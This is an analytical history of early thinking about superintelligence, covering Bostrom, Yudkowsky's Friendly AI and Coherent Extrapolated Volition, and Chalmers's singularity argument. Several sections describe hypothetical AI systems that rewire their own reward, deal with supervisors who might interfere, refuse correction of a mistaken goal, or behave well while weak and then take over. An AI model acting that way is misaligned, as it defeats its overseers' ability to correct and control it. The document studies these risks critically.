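His main example was the doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived and the philosopher John Leslie developed. Suppose there are two urns, one holding ten balls and the other a million, each set numbered from 1, and you don't know which urn is which. You draw a ball from the left urn and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one. If the left urn was equally likely to be either one before the draw, it is now about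 99.999 per cent likely to be the small one. Now suppose the balls are people, numbered in order of birth, and your number is about 60 billion. A number like that is much more likely if 100 billion people ever live than if many trillions do, so, according to the argument, you should think early extinction more likely than you did before.

The doomsday argument can raise the estimated chance that humanity will end after 100 billion people have lived, rather than 100 trillion, from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. Bostrom had once thought the argument was flawed but was no longer sure. Engineering cannot settle the dispute, which is about how to reason from one's own place in history. Bostrom (2009) reported that Leslie put the chance of humanity failing to survive the next five centuries at 30 per cent, partly because of the argument.

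Other old problems could affect the future through what people believe. If people became convinced that no computer could be conscious, they would be less willing to let machines gradually replace humans. If they thought that a person would not survive having his brain scanned, destroyed and simulated on a computer, few would volunteer. Bostrom suggested that if these problems have correct answers that people can reach by thinking hard enough, intelligent civilisations may tend to agree on them. A philosopher who found an answer would then learn something about what civilisations do. This inference is more doubtful, because people could decide whether to copy their brains long before philosophers agreed, and for reasons such as fear of death.

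### A discipline that did not yet exist

One section of the essay is about superintelligence. It comes between the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of alien life and a discussion of uploading and cosmology. In it, Bostrom wrote that the philosophy of superintelligence "has yet to be founded". He thought there was a more than 50 per cent chance that someone would create a superintelligence within 40 years, and that it might happen much sooner.

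Bostrom offered a long list of questions to start with. Some were about ability, such as how much better a humanlike mind would predict things if it ran a million times faster, or how much information a superintelligence would need to rediscover the greatest human inventions. Others were about control, such as whether people could program a superintelligence in advance to be good, or whether this would conflict with flexible thinking. He also asked whether it could outwit people who had taken strict precautions, and whether one superintelligence could control another. Other questions were whether all superintelligences would reach the same conclusions in science and philosophy, and how to count minds that could merge and divide at great speed.

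Bostrom's list included the question of whether people could make a superintelligence good, but omitted the important question of what a good one would want. He doesn't seem to have thought this second question necessary at the time. Elsewhere in the essay, he guessed that much of the understanding people needed did not depend on their long-term goals. He proposed to avoid disputes about values by making recommendations conditional, in the form "if you want A, do X; if you want B, do Y."

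Bostrom expected some readers to dismiss all this as speculation fit for science-fiction writers. He replied that anyone who claims nobody can know anything about the subject is taking a philosophical position and must argue for it. He also wrote that people will base very important decisions on guesses about it, whether they admit it or not, so it is better for those guesses to be informed.

His first reply answers a sceptic who thinks knowledge of the subject is impossible. It is weaker against one who thinks only that the guesses are too unreliable to be worth a philosopher's time, and the best answer to that sceptic would be a result from studying the subject. The point about decisions helps more, because a government that funds AI research without considering superintelligence is in effect guessing that it won't matter. Bostrom still began from this point when he defended studying the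 distant future in *The Future of Humanity*.

Six years after the essay, Horner (2003), in *The error of futurism*, made the kind of sceptical argument Bostrom had asked for, although he was writing about computer ethics in general. He held that forecasters have trouble gathering and processing information, that a prediction about people can change what they do, and that inventions have harmful effects nobody can predict. He also argued that "future event", unlike "sudden event", does not describe a kind of event, because there is only a possibility until the event happens.

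The logical point is a weak objection, since people sensibly insure their houses against fires that are also only possibilities. The practical difficulties are serious for anyone who gives dates, but less so for a philosopher who asks what a certain kind of machine would do if somebody built it, as Bostrom does in part of his essay.

### The machine that rewards itself

Bostrom asked readers to imagine a superintelligence with complete power over its own machinery and a good general understanding of how that machinery works. It might have a robot arm with which to rewire itself, or it might rewrite its own program. He called such a system "autopotent". He thought superintelligences would tend to become autopotent, either because people let them or through their own cunning. Suppose its makers try to motivate it with pleasure. His argument then runs:

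1. The makers give the system a hard physics problem and arrange for it to feel pleasure when it finds the answer.
2. The system's ultimate goal is the pleasure, and the physics is only a way to get it.
3. It can also get the pleasure by rewiring itself, which is easier and can make the pleasure as intense and lasting as possible.
4. So it rewires itself and ignores the physics.

Bostrom concluded that no stable system of this kind could be an egoistic hedonist, caring only about its own pleasure. He proposed giving it an external goal instead. If the system wants a solution to the problem, neither feeling pleasure nor making itself falsely believe it has found one will help. The makers could still include pleasure in the design if they also made the system value keeping its motivation unchanged.

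This argument is good evidence that philosophers could learn something before the machines existed. It doesn't depend on an estimate of computing power or a guess about what the machine is made of. It also corrects the natural mistake people might make of expecting rewards to work as well on a machine that could get at its own reward mechanism as they do on animals. Rewards work on animals partly because animals can't get at the parts of their brains that produce pleasure.

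Step 2 is the weak point. Training a system with rewards does not necessarily make it want rewards. It might instead come to want to solve physics problems, much as a child whose parents praised her piano practice may grow up to love music. Such a system would already have an external goal and might refuse to rewire itself. Bostrom stated the step as a condition ("if its ultimate goal was to experience the reward"), so his reasoning still holds, but whether it applies to a particular machine depends on what goal training gives that machine.

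Bostrom's remedy is also harder to apply than it sounds. A machine can detect that it has solved a problem only through an internal signal. If careless makers define its goal in terms of that signal, the machine could satisfy the goal by changing the signal, which is the original fault again. To avoid this, the makers have to give the machine a goal about the world rather than about its own record of the world. Bostrom did not explain how to do that.

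He added a proviso in brackets that the machine must be convinced its supervisors will not interfere. If it is not convinced, it has a reason to deal with them first. A machine that wants its pleasure to last indefinitely also needs a power supply that will stay secure indefinitely. So a self-rewarding machine could be dangerous as well as useless, though Bostrom did not pursue this in the essay. He came closer to it in *The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012), which argued that sufficiently intelligent systems with many different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones.

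In 1997 Bostrom called his views on the subject "naive, oversimplified and very preliminary". He drew the general lesson that people should not assume human psychology applies to superintelligences. He saw no reason why a mind that could attach pleasure to any activity would choose one with no practical use, unless its makers had designed it to value that activity. He therefore disagreed with people who expected such minds to be scholarly or spiritual by nature.

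### Why the matter seemed urgent

Bostrom gave his reasons for hurrying mainly in a separate paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which set out the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

Bostrom used two estimates of the brain's computing power. The brain has about 100 billion nerve cells with about 5,000 connections each. If each connection carries about 100 signals a second, and each signal contains about 5 bits, the brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Moravec had estimated the computing needed to do the retina's job and scaled it up to the whole brain, which gave 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, about six doublings short of the lower estimate and sixteen short of the higher. If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower estimate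 between 2004 and 2008 and the higher between 2015 and 2024.

Bostrom expected researchers to develop the software by copying the brain's learning rules and the structure it has at birth. This would be very hard if genes specified the cortex in detail, but experiments suggested that they don't. When researchers redirected visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. Neuroscientists might therefore have fairly little to discover, and Bostrom thought they could discover it in about fifteen years, which he called a wild guess.

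Bostrom also argued that superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI, both because of the feedback that Good had described and because one machine could copy another's skills without repeating the training. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), he calculated that if computing speed doubled every two years, machines could think more than a hundred times faster than people within fourteen years of matching them. He acknowledged that improvements might become harder to find, as Hanson had argued.

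Bostrom also wrote in the timing paper that people would probably build superintelligence even if nobody could guarantee that it would never harm humans. Some might not mind if machines gradually displaced humans, and others would want profit or the machines' abilities too much to accept a ban. Each step would also pay for itself, so there would be no obvious place to stop. If he was right, philosophers could not count on a long warning or a delay, and if they needed thirty years to make progress, they had little time to spare in 1997.

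Hardware advanced on schedule, and in a 2005 postscript Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate, but that general AI seemed to have had no dramatic breakthrough. It was too early to test his forecast, because he had expected AI researchers to wait up to ten more years for machines of that power. In 2008 he explained that he had outlined "the case for" superintelligence by about 2033 without meaning to deny that there was a case against it, and he put the probability at less than 50 per cent. That is compatible with his 1997 estimate, which ran to about 2037, but a reader of the original paper could easily have thought he was more confident.

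### From forecasting to design

In 1997 Bostrom treated a superintelligence's motives mainly as something for philosophers to predict, but in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* he treated them as something for its makers to choose. He granted that if ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence, a superintelligence could easily be better at it than people. But he argued that its designers would set its original motives and that it might then be too powerful to stop, so they had to get the motives right beforehand.

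Bostrom now needed moral philosophers as well as specialists in probability or the mind, because he could no longer set disputes about values aside. A forecaster can describe what will happen if people want different things, but a designer has to choose among those wants. Values had already mattered in his track hypothesis, according to which the future depends on what influential people most deeply want.

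In the new paper, Bostrom argues that a machine would keep its top goal. This would not stop a machine from rewarding itself if its only goal were pleasure, because it could fully achieve that goal by rewiring itself. The argument therefore supports his earlier advice to choose a goal in the outside world, and makes it more important to choose the right one.

Bostrom proposed that the superintelligence's goal should include giving a significant share of the benefits to at least all humans, and probably to many other sentient creatures. If the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share could give someone a very long and very good life, so people need not argue much about the exact division. That leaves one less dispute to settle before superintelligence is built. But the argument applies only to benefits that people can divide, so it would not settle the dispute between de Garis's Terras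 and Cosmists, however much wealth there was.

Bostrom called the paper a "cartoonish sketch". He did not say which moral questions philosophers should answer first, and he cited Yudkowsky for the idea of making friendliness the top goal. He may not have wanted philosophers to answer many. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, reports that Bostrom expected superintelligent minds to make conventional philosophy obsolete. Bostrom compared the philosopher to someone digging a subway line with a shovel when a bulldozer will arrive the next day. That person might do better to put up a signpost so that the bulldozer starts digging in the right place. On this view, philosophers should concentrate on what a superintelligence could not do for them, above all giving it a reason to help.

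### Whether to speed up or slow down

Bostrom ended the 2003 paper by asking whether people should speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if they built it "with great care, as soon as possible". He assumed that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it eventually, so people will have to face its dangers. But a superintelligence could help them with other dangers, especially advanced nanotechnology, the ability to build things with atomic precision, which people might use for war or terrorism. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it without that help and then face superintelligence as well.

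Suppose that nanotechnology has a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity if people face it without superintelligence, and that superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance whenever it arrives. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 30 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, the total risk is 44 per cent, which is 20 per cent plus 30 per cent of the remaining 80.

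This leaves out what people could do with the extra time. If they used it to reduce the risk from superintelligence to below 12.5 per cent, waiting would become the better choice. If nanotechnology were less dangerous or much further off, a smaller reduction would be enough. Bostrom's recommendation therefore depends on how much preparation would help, which he did not estimate. Good left the same question open in his 1965 paper, when he called for the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine.

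In his 1997 essay, Bostrom thought it plausible that superhuman AI would quickly lead to nanotechnology, and that nanotechnology would quickly lead to superhuman AI by letting people build much faster copies of the best human brains. This weakens both the reason to hurry and the reason to wait, because if nanotechnology came first, people would not have to survive with it alone for long, but they would also gain little time to prepare.

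Bostrom was more cautious in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, his reply to critics in the journal *Futures*. He left open whether machine intelligence would raise or lower the overall risk. Even if its risks outweighed its benefits, he wrote, it was "very far from obvious" that trying to slow it down would reduce those risks.

### How philosophers responded

Philosophers seem to have published little about the proposal at the time, though a thorough search of their journals might find more. In the 1997 essay, Bostrom thanked Derek Parfit, Nancy Cartwright, Colin Howson, John Leslie and others for discussions and comments on some of his ideas, but they may not have agreed with him or discussed superintelligence at all. According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom's doctoral work on the doomsday argument baffled his advisers, who respected him but rarely agreed with his conclusions and mostly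 left him alone.

Bostrom knew that the subject had a poor academic reputation. He belonged to the transhumanist movement, whose members want to use technology to overcome human limitations. In *Foundations of Transhumanism* (1997), a message to fellow members, he warned that a master's student who wanted to write about their ideas would struggle to persuade her professors that they were more than science fiction and entertaining speculation. In 1998 he circulated a draft of the movement's principles, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, which called for serious effort to understand future technologies and their long-term consequences.

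The fullest known exchange took place in 2003, when the journal *Futures* published *When Machines Outsmart Humans* with a set of commentaries. Bostrom opened the article by saying that AI raised profound ethical and political issues that philosophers "ought to start thinking about". Most of the objections he quoted in his reply were about whether superhuman machines would arrive or how much they would matter. Ellen Jenkins thought he had confused progress on AI's modest aims with progress towards such machines. She also took comfort in people's ability to "just be", without thinking, and Bostrom answered that several gadgets in a box under his bed did exactly that.

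Jerry Ravetz thought anyone who knew how often computer systems go wrong would stop believing in ever-smarter machines. Bostrom replied that human brains work fairly reliably with unreliable parts, so a machine modelled on the brain might tolerate faults too.

Steve Fuller, who studies how societies produce and use knowledge, accepted the forecast but doubted its importance. He thought the course of history depends on what large numbers of reasonably well-off people can use, so he would worry more if Bostrom could show that middle-class people would have superhuman machines. Bostrom replied that people could copy the machines cheaply, and that even a few of them could have large effects through their inventions. On Fuller's view, society could adapt as the machines spread, and the goals of the first one would matter less. Bostrom's reply implied that waiting for the machines to become common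 might mean acting too late.

Rakesh Kapoor came closest to asking what superintelligent machines should value. He complained that AI "is value-less and soul-less", with no link to human morality, and asked whether it would help with poverty, hunger and war. Bostrom answered that a technology need not solve all of these problems to be worth having. He did not mention that designers could give a machine values, although that was the main point of his other paper that year.

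## Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, 1996 to 2008

Bostrom credited the idea of a friendly top goal to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who never went to college and had at first wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. In a 1998 post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky described reading in a library book by Vinge that the world would one day "pass beyond our understanding". He first thought that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

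A few months later he published an online essay, *Staring Into The Singularity*. Yudkowsky (1996), then seventeen, announced it that November in a post titled *Sites* to the Extropians mailing list. He wrote that the essay explained why discussing life after the singularity was futile and offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get there as fast as possible. In *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) quotes an opening to the essay in which Yudkowsky calculates that machines doing their own research would bring about the singularity in 2021 and says that he would like to do it sooner.

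### Why he was in a hurry

Hurrying made sense only if people could trust a superintelligence to do what was right, as Yudkowsky still did in the 1998 debate. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, one of a series of autobiographical posts from 2008, he recalls a 1997 argument for that trust, which he liked to call formal. He argued roughly that if life had no meaning, nothing anyone did would matter, so people could ignore that possibility when deciding what to do. If life did have a meaning, a superintelligence would discover it and feel compelled to act on it. Either way, people would lose nothing by building one.

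Yudkowsky later decided that he had confused what is right with what would persuade every possible mind. Bostrom's park-bench machine could follow a perfect argument that people ought not to die and still keep making benches, because nothing in it responds to such arguments. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky described his old view of morality as "mysterious" and called it an embarrassing error.

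Bostrom had raised this doubt at the time. In an exchange he posted on 6 December, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that if something really is the moral thing to do, superhuman minds will be bound by the same reasoning as people. Bostrom answered that some very intelligent humans are very wicked, and that he didn't see why this should become impossible above some level of intelligence.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed an institution for reaching the singularity. This plan to bring about superintelligence led to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit corporation whose founding he led in July 2000. The organisation later became known for warning about superintelligence and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

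### When he changed his mind

By Yudkowsky's own account, his views changed gradually. In 2004 he wrote that he had made a huge philosophical blunder about morality at sixteen and did not admit there was a problem until he was twenty (1999 or 2000). From then on he worked on making AI safe, but partly as a precaution. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he says that in 2001 he still didn't think he knew whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

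Yudkowsky dates the real break in his thinking to some time after 2002, and it came from a science-fiction story he was trying to write. The plot needed a mindless physical effect that forced certain outcomes. He already thought of human intelligence and natural selection as opposites. With this third example, he saw that all three were what he called optimisation processes, which narrow the future to a small range of possibilities. That description doesn't specify which range, so a designer could in principle give such a process any goal and it would steer towards it.

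He then looked back at the AI he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. As far as the design made sense, it would have filled the universe with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and unused stores of energy. He asked how he could have missed this "for six damned years", which suggests that he realized it in 2003, the year given in LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*. He warned that he was unsure of the order of events and that people who had been there had already corrected him once.

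### Designing an AI that can learn what its makers meant

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) therefore dates from the middle of this change. In it, Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and does not harm them, including AI that becomes far more intelligent than they are. He ruled out any method that depended on the AI staying stupid or believing something false, since such a method would eventually fail.

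Yudkowsky took his standard of caution from engineering. A cautious person forecasting a toll bridge's income assumes that half the expected number of drivers will use it, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times the expected number will, mostly in fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to think like the engineer and assume that an AI might reach superintelligence within weeks or hours, and that they could not risk an unrecoverable error in the first version. A traffic-control AI might put a few million drivers at risk, while a superintelligence would affect billions of people. He thought that, on a strictly arithmetical view, a 0.1 per cent chance of creating a superintelligence should therefore count as much as the certainty of creating a traffic-control AI, since 0.1 per cent of the six billion people then alive is six million.

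Yudkowsky knew that assuming a very fast rise to superintelligence as a design precaution was not evidence that it would happen. But he also thought it was the most likely outcome, and readers could easily take the precaution as support for his forecast.

Yudkowsky divided the problem into three parts. "Content" is what a Friendly AI should decide in particular cases, "acquisition" is its ability to learn this, and "structure" is whatever makes it want to learn. He thought only structure was specific to Friendly AI, and he wrote that theorising about content was worse than useless without the other two. If an AI wanted to learn what its makers meant and was able to, it could correct their mistakes about ethics. If it did not want to, its safety would depend on how well the programmers had worded its moral rules, even if the list of rules was perfect.

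### Why mistakes in the first goals would last

Yudkowsky, like Bostrom, thought that a machine would judge any new goal by its current goal and would usually reject the new one. He applied this idea to an AI that rewrites its own program.

Suppose programmers want to make people happy but mistakenly train an AI to value smiles. They notice the error and offer to correct it. The AI predicts ten billion smiles a day if it keeps its goal and six billion if it accepts the correction, so it refuses, even if it understands that the programmers meant happiness. But it accepts any change that makes it better at producing smiles, so it becomes more capable and keeps the mistaken goal.

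Programmers might not notice in time that they had given an AI the wrong goal. In a contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learns from pictures of happy, smiling people. At first it makes people smile, and its programmers take this as proof that the method works. Once it is clever enough to invent molecular machinery, it fills the universe with microscopic smiling faces. Its goal is the same throughout, but while it is weak, making real people smile is the best way to pursue it. For Yudkowsky, the chance to set a machine's goals could end well before the machine took over.

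Yudkowsky also warned that an AI that improved itself by trial and error, or by a process like evolution, might not keep any goal for long, which is close to what de Garis expected of artilects. Programmers therefore needed both a good first goal and a method of self-improvement that would preserve it.

One partial solution is to make the goal itself open to correction. If the AI in the example wanted whatever its programmers had meant, and treated "smiles" only as a first guess, it would welcome being told the guess was wrong. Yudkowsky said a correctable goal was one of the first things he looked for once he admitted there was a problem. But the AI would still protect its deeper goal, including any mistake in it about whose meaning counts or how to discover that meaning.

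### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, tried to say what that deeper goal should be. He started with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands Fred box A has given him what he asked for without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred wants in the sense in which he wants box B. He proposed that the first superintelligence should work out the volition of humanity as a whole and act on that. It would proceed roughly as follows:

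1. It builds a model of each living person's mind, in as much detail as it needs.
2. It predicts what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished to be, and had grown up further alongside everyone else.
3. It estimates how far to trust each prediction. A prediction counts for less if the person could go several ways, if their wishes contradict each other, or if the result is so far from their present views that they could not understand it.
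4. It looks for wishes that many people would share and few would strongly oppose. A strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent.
5. It asks what these shared wishes imply about the program that should run next. This could be an improved version of the same procedure, something completely different, or nothing at all.
6. If the predictions are too chaotic to give an answer, it stops and calls a programmer, or shuts down safely.

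The second step is to imagine the person as more like who he wishes to be, as well as better informed. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred were more the person he wished to be, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky did not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

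The fourth step would require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. But within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky began to doubt that these rules belonged in the starting program. If a change always required a compromise, people might never be able to get rid of the programmers' first attempt. He left the old passage in and added the correction.

Yudkowsky meant the proposal to spare the programmers from settling ethics beforehand. He complained that everyone else had a short list of moral principles for AI, and that nobody asked what would happen if the list was wrong. He pointed out that people in 1800, including most abolitionists, would have been horrified by parts of American life in 2000. If someone had made the morality of 1800 permanent, nobody could have corrected it. A short list also leaves things out. People have hundreds of drives, and a machine that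 respected ten of them might sacrifice the others.

To check that he was being fair, Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless, because they would never agree. He could tell them not to trust their present opinions and to consult everyone, and he thought they would give him the same advice.

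Like Good's idea of asking a machine to solve moral philosophy, this is a form of delegation, but Yudkowsky's machine would predict what people would conclude. He hoped to turn that into a question of fact. The programmers must still do some of the philosophy, because they have to decide whose minds to include and what it means to be more the person one wished to be. Yudkowsky granted that handing the decision to humanity "is still a decision", and that different starting definitions might lead to different permanent results.

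A reader, Christian Rovner, objected that the procedure could let a majority do terrible things to a minority. Yudkowsky had admitted that if 80 per cent of people were still selfish after this improvement, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. Rovner thought some rights should hold whatever the majority wanted.

Yudkowsky replied that a machine could only learn about such rights from people. If the programmers wrote in their own list, they would be imposing their morality on everyone, and he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong himself. He added that a collective decision could later give each person complete independence, but that if the programmers began with complete independence, nobody could go back and improve the rules. As a safeguard, he suggested a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the machine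 off.

The reply is a strong argument against writing in a fixed list, but it doesn't fully answer Rovner. If the majority excluded the minority, the exclusion could be just as permanent as anything the programmers wrote. The Last Judge also brings back the problem the procedure was meant to avoid, because one person's present morality would decide the matter. A judge from 1800, for example, might have vetoed the society of 2000. Yudkowsky saw this problem and left open whether the plan needed such a judge.

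### What the 2008 chapter said about timing

Yudkowsky put the case to academic readers in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2006). He had a draft ready in August 2006, and Oxford University Press published it in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. He began by saying the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. One example he named was the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a superintelligence will do something merely because it could, which can produce false hopes as easily as false fears.

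He also explained why an AI can correct some of its makers' mistakes. Suppose someone had invented computers before telescopes, and programmers who thought the Sun went round the Earth had built a general AI. If they understood how to reason from evidence, the AI would in time discover the truth about the planets without their help. It would have a reason to correct its belief, since accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, but no similar reason to correct a mistaken goal. He therefore wanted programmers to give an AI their ends and not their favourite means, such as a particular political system, which they may be wrong to believe works.

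He argued that nobody could invent a safety method at the last minute and add it to a finished machine. Researchers had spent decades improving neural networks without thinking about safety, and could not easily see how the networks reached their decisions. If safety required a different kind of design, someone had to start developing it early enough to have it ready when the older methods became powerful. The people who would do this work also needed years of full-time training before it became urgent.

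This argument goes further than Good's request for discussion because it gives a reason why even brilliant late work would fail. Acting on it also increases the risk of wasting early work on a design that nobody builds. Yudkowsky's plan therefore depended on his own side building the first superintelligence, or on persuading whoever would build it to change their methods.

### A job outside the universities

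The Singularity Institute let Yudkowsky work on this full-time, which a university was unlikely to pay someone without a degree to do. It also let him publish quickly. *Creating Friendly AI* took him about eight months, and he released it less than a year after the institute's founding. By comparison, he posted a draft chapter for an academic book online in 2002, and the book came out in 2007. By 2004 he said that everything he had tried to write in the previous three years no longer matched his thinking by the time he published it.

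Yudkowsky circulated what he called an "open commentary" version of *Creating Friendly AI* "in the community first" instead of sending it through peer review. Goertzel called the finished text the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years, and Drexler praised it too. But readers who already belonged to the same circle were unlikely to ask whether the whole approach was mistaken, which a hostile reviewer might have done.

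Much of the discussion took place on SL4, a mailing list for people who already took the singularity seriously. In 2004 Yudkowsky announced that people must donate to the institute before arguing there about what humanity's extrapolated volition would decide. He thought arguing about morality was so enjoyable that it would stop people doing anything useful. A $10 donation allowed 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 allowed argument until the singularity. People could still point out problems or discuss the technical work without paying.

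The rule kept the list on the subject he considered hardest, but it also discouraged the kind of work Bostrom and de Garis had wanted from philosophers, because anyone trying to show that the procedure would lead to a bad result has to say what it would decide. Yudkowsky allowed people to report problems, but warned that he would bill anyone who used this as an excuse to speculate.

Goertzel knew the institute in its early years and later wrote critically about it. He recalls that its supporters expected Yudkowsky to produce a breakthrough any day, and that he often heard people say Yudkowsky might be the only person alive clever enough to solve the problem. Mistakes are hard to find in that atmosphere. But Goertzel was looking back from 2015, and he was trying to build general AI himself, so he had his own reasons to resist the warnings.

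His main objection is that Yudkowsky and Bostrom show that a disaster is possible and then often talk as if they had shown that it is likely. He also thinks they treat the faults of reward-maximising machines as faults of AI in general. The first complaint does little to weaken the case for early study, since Good had already argued that a small chance is enough when the stakes are high. It matters much more to someone deciding whether to stop or restrict AI research, since doing so has large drawbacks of its own. The second complaint affects the argument that goals persist, because that argument assumes a machine with a definite goal to protect.

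Hanson raised a different doubt in a 2008 exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that plans to build tools that help it build better tools, and promises investors that it will soon outgrow the rest of the world economy. Most investors would want to know why this company should succeed when so many others have improved their own tools without taking over. Yudkowsky answered that earlier inventors improved their tools while their brains stayed the same, whereas an AI could improve the part of itself that does the inventing. That difference is real, but it does not show how large each improvement would be, which is what Hanson doubted.

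The isolation had lasting effects. In 2012, when the institute was nearly twelve years old, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about how the institute had been run, or mistaken for reasons it had not yet clearly explained in writing. An academic department might have been much slower to take up the subject, but its members would have had to write their arguments down for people who disagreed with them.

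### From designing the goals to not building the machine

Yudkowsky no longer expects anyone to get the first goals right in time. He and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding would kill everyone. They call for an international agreement to stop its development, and they think people can still prevent the disaster because nobody has built a superintelligence yet. In 2004 Yudkowsky had wanted his own institute to finish a safe design before anyone else built a superintelligence by accident. In the book, the remaining choice is whether to build one at all, and that choice belongs mainly to governments.

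## David Chalmers's 2010 paper and Bostrom's 2014 book

David Chalmers was well known among philosophers for his work on consciousness when the organisers of the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York invited him to speak. He then wrote *The Singularity*, which the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published in 2010. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers recalled thinking about an intelligence explosion as a graduate student in the early 1990s, when he felt as if he had invented the idea. He first came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997.

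Chalmers regretted that academics had neglected the subject. Good was an eminent academic, but few people appreciated his 1965 article at the time. Most later discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops, where few philosophers would have come across it. Chalmers set out the argument in numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected its conclusion would have to say which premise was false and why.

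### From human-level AI to superintelligence

In the paper, "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" means a superintelligence. Chalmers then argued as follows, adding to every step the condition "absent defeaters", which means roughly that nothing gets in the way:

1. People will create AI before long.
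2. Once they have AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. AI+ will in turn lead to AI++ soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

In Chalmers's 2010 paper, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers thought it more likely than not that human-level AI would arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. He distrusted forecasts based on faster hardware because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right software. His long time frame makes the argument easier to defend but leaves open when to start preparing.

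Chalmers expected human-level AI mainly because he thought the brain is a machine, and that if people can simulate it closely enough, the simulation will behave as intelligently as the original. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

By 2012 Chalmers relied less on the argument from evolution. Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had pointed out that intelligence might evolve on very few planets. Observers would exist only on those planets, so the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth may tell us little about how hard it is to produce.

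To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers needed what he called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people cannot produce more intelligent children by getting better at it. Similarly, making a brain simulation more exact does not make it more intelligent. His best argument for human-level AI therefore gives little direct support to the step from AI to AI+. He replied that simulated brains running at high speed could help researchers find an extendible method, such as a learning algorithm.

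The step to superintelligence depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a superintelligence has to be a hundred times as intelligent as a human, and each machine can design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, a series starting from the human level reaches superintelligence in 49 steps. If the gains instead keep halving, as in the example applied to Good's argument, the series never reaches superintelligence.

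To support the thesis that each machine could design a proportionately more intelligent successor, Chalmers compared Turing with an average person. Turing was only somewhat better at designing things, but he designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. This shows that a little extra ability can produce a much better invention. It is weaker evidence for the thesis, because a computer of Turing's time was far less intelligent than Turing.

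Chalmers also showed that the argument needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps a machine create machines with more of the same ability. It doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. Other abilities will also grow if they are linked to the first closely enough. He thought this more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness, and suggested that some measures of intelligence might have little connection with wisdom. A superintelligence might therefore be a poor source of moral advice, because its programming ability could grow far more than its moral judgement.

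### What could stop it

A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers distinguished bad circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources, from a lack of motivation. People might not want to build intelligent machines, governments might forbid it, or the machines might decline to create successors. He kept the definition narrow because if a defeater could be any reason superintelligence failed to appear, the qualifier "absent defeaters" would make his argument trivial.

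Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was motivational. His argument therefore leaves people more choice than Vinge's, since Vinge expected competition to defeat any attempt at prevention. But when Chalmers discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they generally agreed that the United States would not try it, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build the machines first.

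### Constraints on the machine

If people build such machines, they can try to constrain them in two ways. Chalmers called limits on a machine's abilities or values "internal constraints" and limits on its contact with people "external constraints".

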